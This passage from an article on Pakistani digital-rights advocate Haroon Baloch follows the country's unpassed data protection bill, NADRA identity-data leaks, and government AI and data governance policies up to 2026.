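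Under the paper's proposals, she would have taken her complaint to the commission, which would have been responsible for tracing the leak and could have investigated NADRA as well as the clerk. The tribunal would then have heard the case. The recommendations do not mention compensation, though the GDPR provides for it. Under the 2005 bill, her complaint would probably have failed because the bill exempted the government.

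### Baloch's comments on NADRA in 2022

In July 2022 Baloch, then senior program manager at Bytes for All, commented on the identity database in a Dawn article about people who could not get a Computerised National Identity Card (CNIC). Pakistanis need the card to vote, open a bank account or use many public services. NADRA had refused one to Rubina, a 21-year-old in Karachi, because she could not produce the card of her father, who had abandoned her. After three years of attempts, she went to the Sindh High Court, which ordered NADRA to issue the card on the basis of her mother's record.

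NADRA said it had issued about 120 million cards, to 96 percent of the population. The percentage presumably refers to adults, since Pakistan had well over 200 million people. About 300 public and private service providers, including the tax department and mobile companies, had access to NADRA's database.

Baloch was concerned about the people already in the register. He said that breaches were particularly risky for journalists, activists and religious and ethnic minorities. "Citizens are not aware of the use of their biometric data," he told the reporter. He added that misuse of the personal data attached to a biometric identity could also harm a person's family. A single record in the register does name several relatives. In the same article, Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation said women often complained that someone had used their leaked information to harass or blackmail them.

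NADRA officials denied that the data had been compromised and said that the database had a multi-layer security system "which makes hacking impossible". That claim is too strong for any computer system. An employee or one of the 300 outside users could also leak data without hacking anything.

Khan (2026) wrote in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* that a government inquiry had reportedly found that the personal details of 2.7 million citizens were compromised between 2019 and 2023, a period that includes the month of NADRA's denial. Khan's account does not establish whether hackers or insiders were responsible, so it contradicts NADRA's claim that the data was safe more directly than its claim about hacking.

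In 2022, Salman Sufi, head of the prime minister's Strategic Reforms Unit, responded for the government by promising a data privacy policy "very soon", with punishment for data theft.

### Data protection law in 2026

Pakistan still had no data protection law in late August 2026. The IT ministry had published a Personal Data Protection Bill in 2023, after several earlier drafts, but Parliament had not passed it. The bill would enact several of the 2017 proposals, according to DLA Piper and the Chambers legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

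| Proposal in 2017 | Bill of 2023 | Law in force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authority | A National Commission for Personal Data Protection, within six months of the law's start | No data protection authority |
| Coverage of government | The definition of a data controller includes the government | No general data protection law for public or private bodies |
| Consent that people can withdraw | Withdrawal by written notice | An offence of using identity information without authorisation |
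| Accountability for breaches | Notice within 72 hours where there is a risk to people's rights; fines of up to US$2 million for unlawful processing | No general duty to report a breach |

The bill keeps the distinction between controllers and processors that Gilani and colleagues wanted to abolish. It also adopts the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, though they had doubted that small Pakistani firms could meet it.

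For now, the woman in the example would have much the same remedies as in 2017. She would complain to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency, which has taken over these cases from the Federal Investigation Agency, and she could still apply to the PTA. Chambers found no publicly reported fine for a breach of individual privacy as of January 2026.

If the bill became law, NADRA would have to notify her and the commission of a serious breach. She would complain to NADRA first, then go to the commission if NADRA failed to resolve the matter. She would have to certify that she had not taken her complaint to any other forum or court, so a victim who had gone straight to the cybercrime agency might lose access to the commission. The bill has no procedure for collective complaints, so each of the 2.7 million people in the NADRA case would have to file separately.

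Supporters of a data protection law disagree about how much work remains. Khan thinks the drafting is largely complete and blames a lack of political will. He also argues that foreign banks, hospitals and technology companies may refuse to send personal data to a country without a privacy law, which would hurt an industry that exports about $4.5 billion a year. Gilani and colleagues made a similar commercial argument in 2017.

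In *Draft National Data Governance Policy* (2026), its comments on a related government policy, the Digital Rights Foundation lists unresolved problems in the bill, including the scope of consent, the rules for sending data abroad and the independence of the regulator. Independence matters most in a case like NADRA's, because the regulator would have to investigate part of the state. Without it, the law could satisfy foreign customers but do little for citizens whose data the government had lost.

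### Government policies on AI and data

While the bill waited, the government adopted or drafted policies that assume a data protection law. The cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Policy on 31 July 2025. The policy calls for training up to a million people by 2030 and using AI chatbots in public services such as health and education. In Dawn's *Governing AI* (2025), the director of Bolo Bhi, the group that had challenged the old website-blocking committee, welcomed the policy but objected that it referred to parts of the unpassed bill. Without that law, citizens have no data protection regulator to approach if a public service feeds their records into an AI system. Parliament had not debated the policy, which also provides for a directorate to issue guidelines on data breaches and "fake news".

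The IT ministry's draft National Data Governance Policy of 2026 depends even more heavily on the missing law. It covers how public bodies store and exchange data, and would require every federal agency to appoint a chief data officer to oversee legal use and compliance, according to Dunya News' *Regulatory authority planned to oversee data governance in federal institutions* (2026).

The Digital Rights Foundation praised several features of the draft, including the principle that the state holds government data in trust for the people and a right for citizens to human review of automated decisions. But the draft grants rights over personal data only "as provided by applicable personal data protection law", and it leaves supervision of those rights to an authority that does not exist. Under the draft, the Pakistan Digital Authority would write rules, grant approvals and order corrections without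 independent oversight, and it disclaims responsibility for individuals' data rights.

The policy would also connect federal and provincial databases through a national exchange called WASL. The foundation warned that this could expose the project to a constitutional challenge. It cited Kenya, where the High Court halted a digital identity scheme in 2021 and its successor in 2023 because the government had not assessed the risks to personal data. The broad reading of Article 14 that Gilani and colleagues described makes a similar challenge plausible in Pakistan, although the Kenyan decisions do not bind Pakistani judges.

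Provincial governments would only be "encouraged" to adopt the policy. Punjab's Safe City authority is a provincial body, so the policy might not fill the gap that the 2017 paper identified in the authority's rules on camera footage.

Two other measures concern the government's internal procedures. Bhutta (2026) reports in *Information security system okayed* that the cabinet has approved an information security framework for public bodies. In December, Usman Malik (2026) reported in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI* that federal bodies must now consult the IT ministry on digital policy. Better security could prevent some leaks, but neither measure is a substitute for a data protection law.

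### Program work and later writing

Baloch's work at Bytes for All had meanwhile expanded from research into management. An undated IHRB profile lists him as program manager, responsible for research and policy advocacy on expression, association, assembly and privacy online. He was also running a project to develop "protection mechanisms" for civil society organisations and human rights defenders.

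The profile probably dates from around March 2018, when IHRB published his commentary on network shutdowns. It does not give the project's funder, timetable or results. "Protection mechanisms" could mean digital security training, legal aid, emergency relocation or something else, so the scale and effect of this work are unknown.

The announcements of two later Bytes for All reports don't list authors, and there is no evidence that Baloch worked on either. *Online hatred pushing minorities to the periphery* (2021), produced with Minority Rights Group, analysed hate speech against religious minorities on Twitter and Facebook in 2019 and 2020. In 2024 Bytes for All linked the growth of the internet to a rise in blasphemy prosecutions and called for better access to lawyers for the accused, according to a statement republished by IFEX (2024), a network of free-expression groups.

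The News on Sunday, a Pakistani weekly, lists four articles by a Haroon Baloch from around the start of 2023. The list has no biography to confirm that this is the same person, but the subjects fit his work: the PTA's action against Wikipedia, social media in Karachi's local elections, the government's demand that Google open a compliance office in Islamabad, and AI. The summary of the last article, *Brace for the year of AI*, predicts that AI will play a significant role in shaping the future, but is too general to show his views on regulating it.

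Baloch's latest confirmed post is senior program manager, which he held in July 2022. His Paydesk profile has a phone verification from November 2023 and two portfolio entries dated 4 April 2024. One of those entries is his 2018 IHRB commentary, so the date is probably when someone added it to the site. The profile still lists his earlier title, researcher and advocacy officer, so it does not establish what job he held in 2024.
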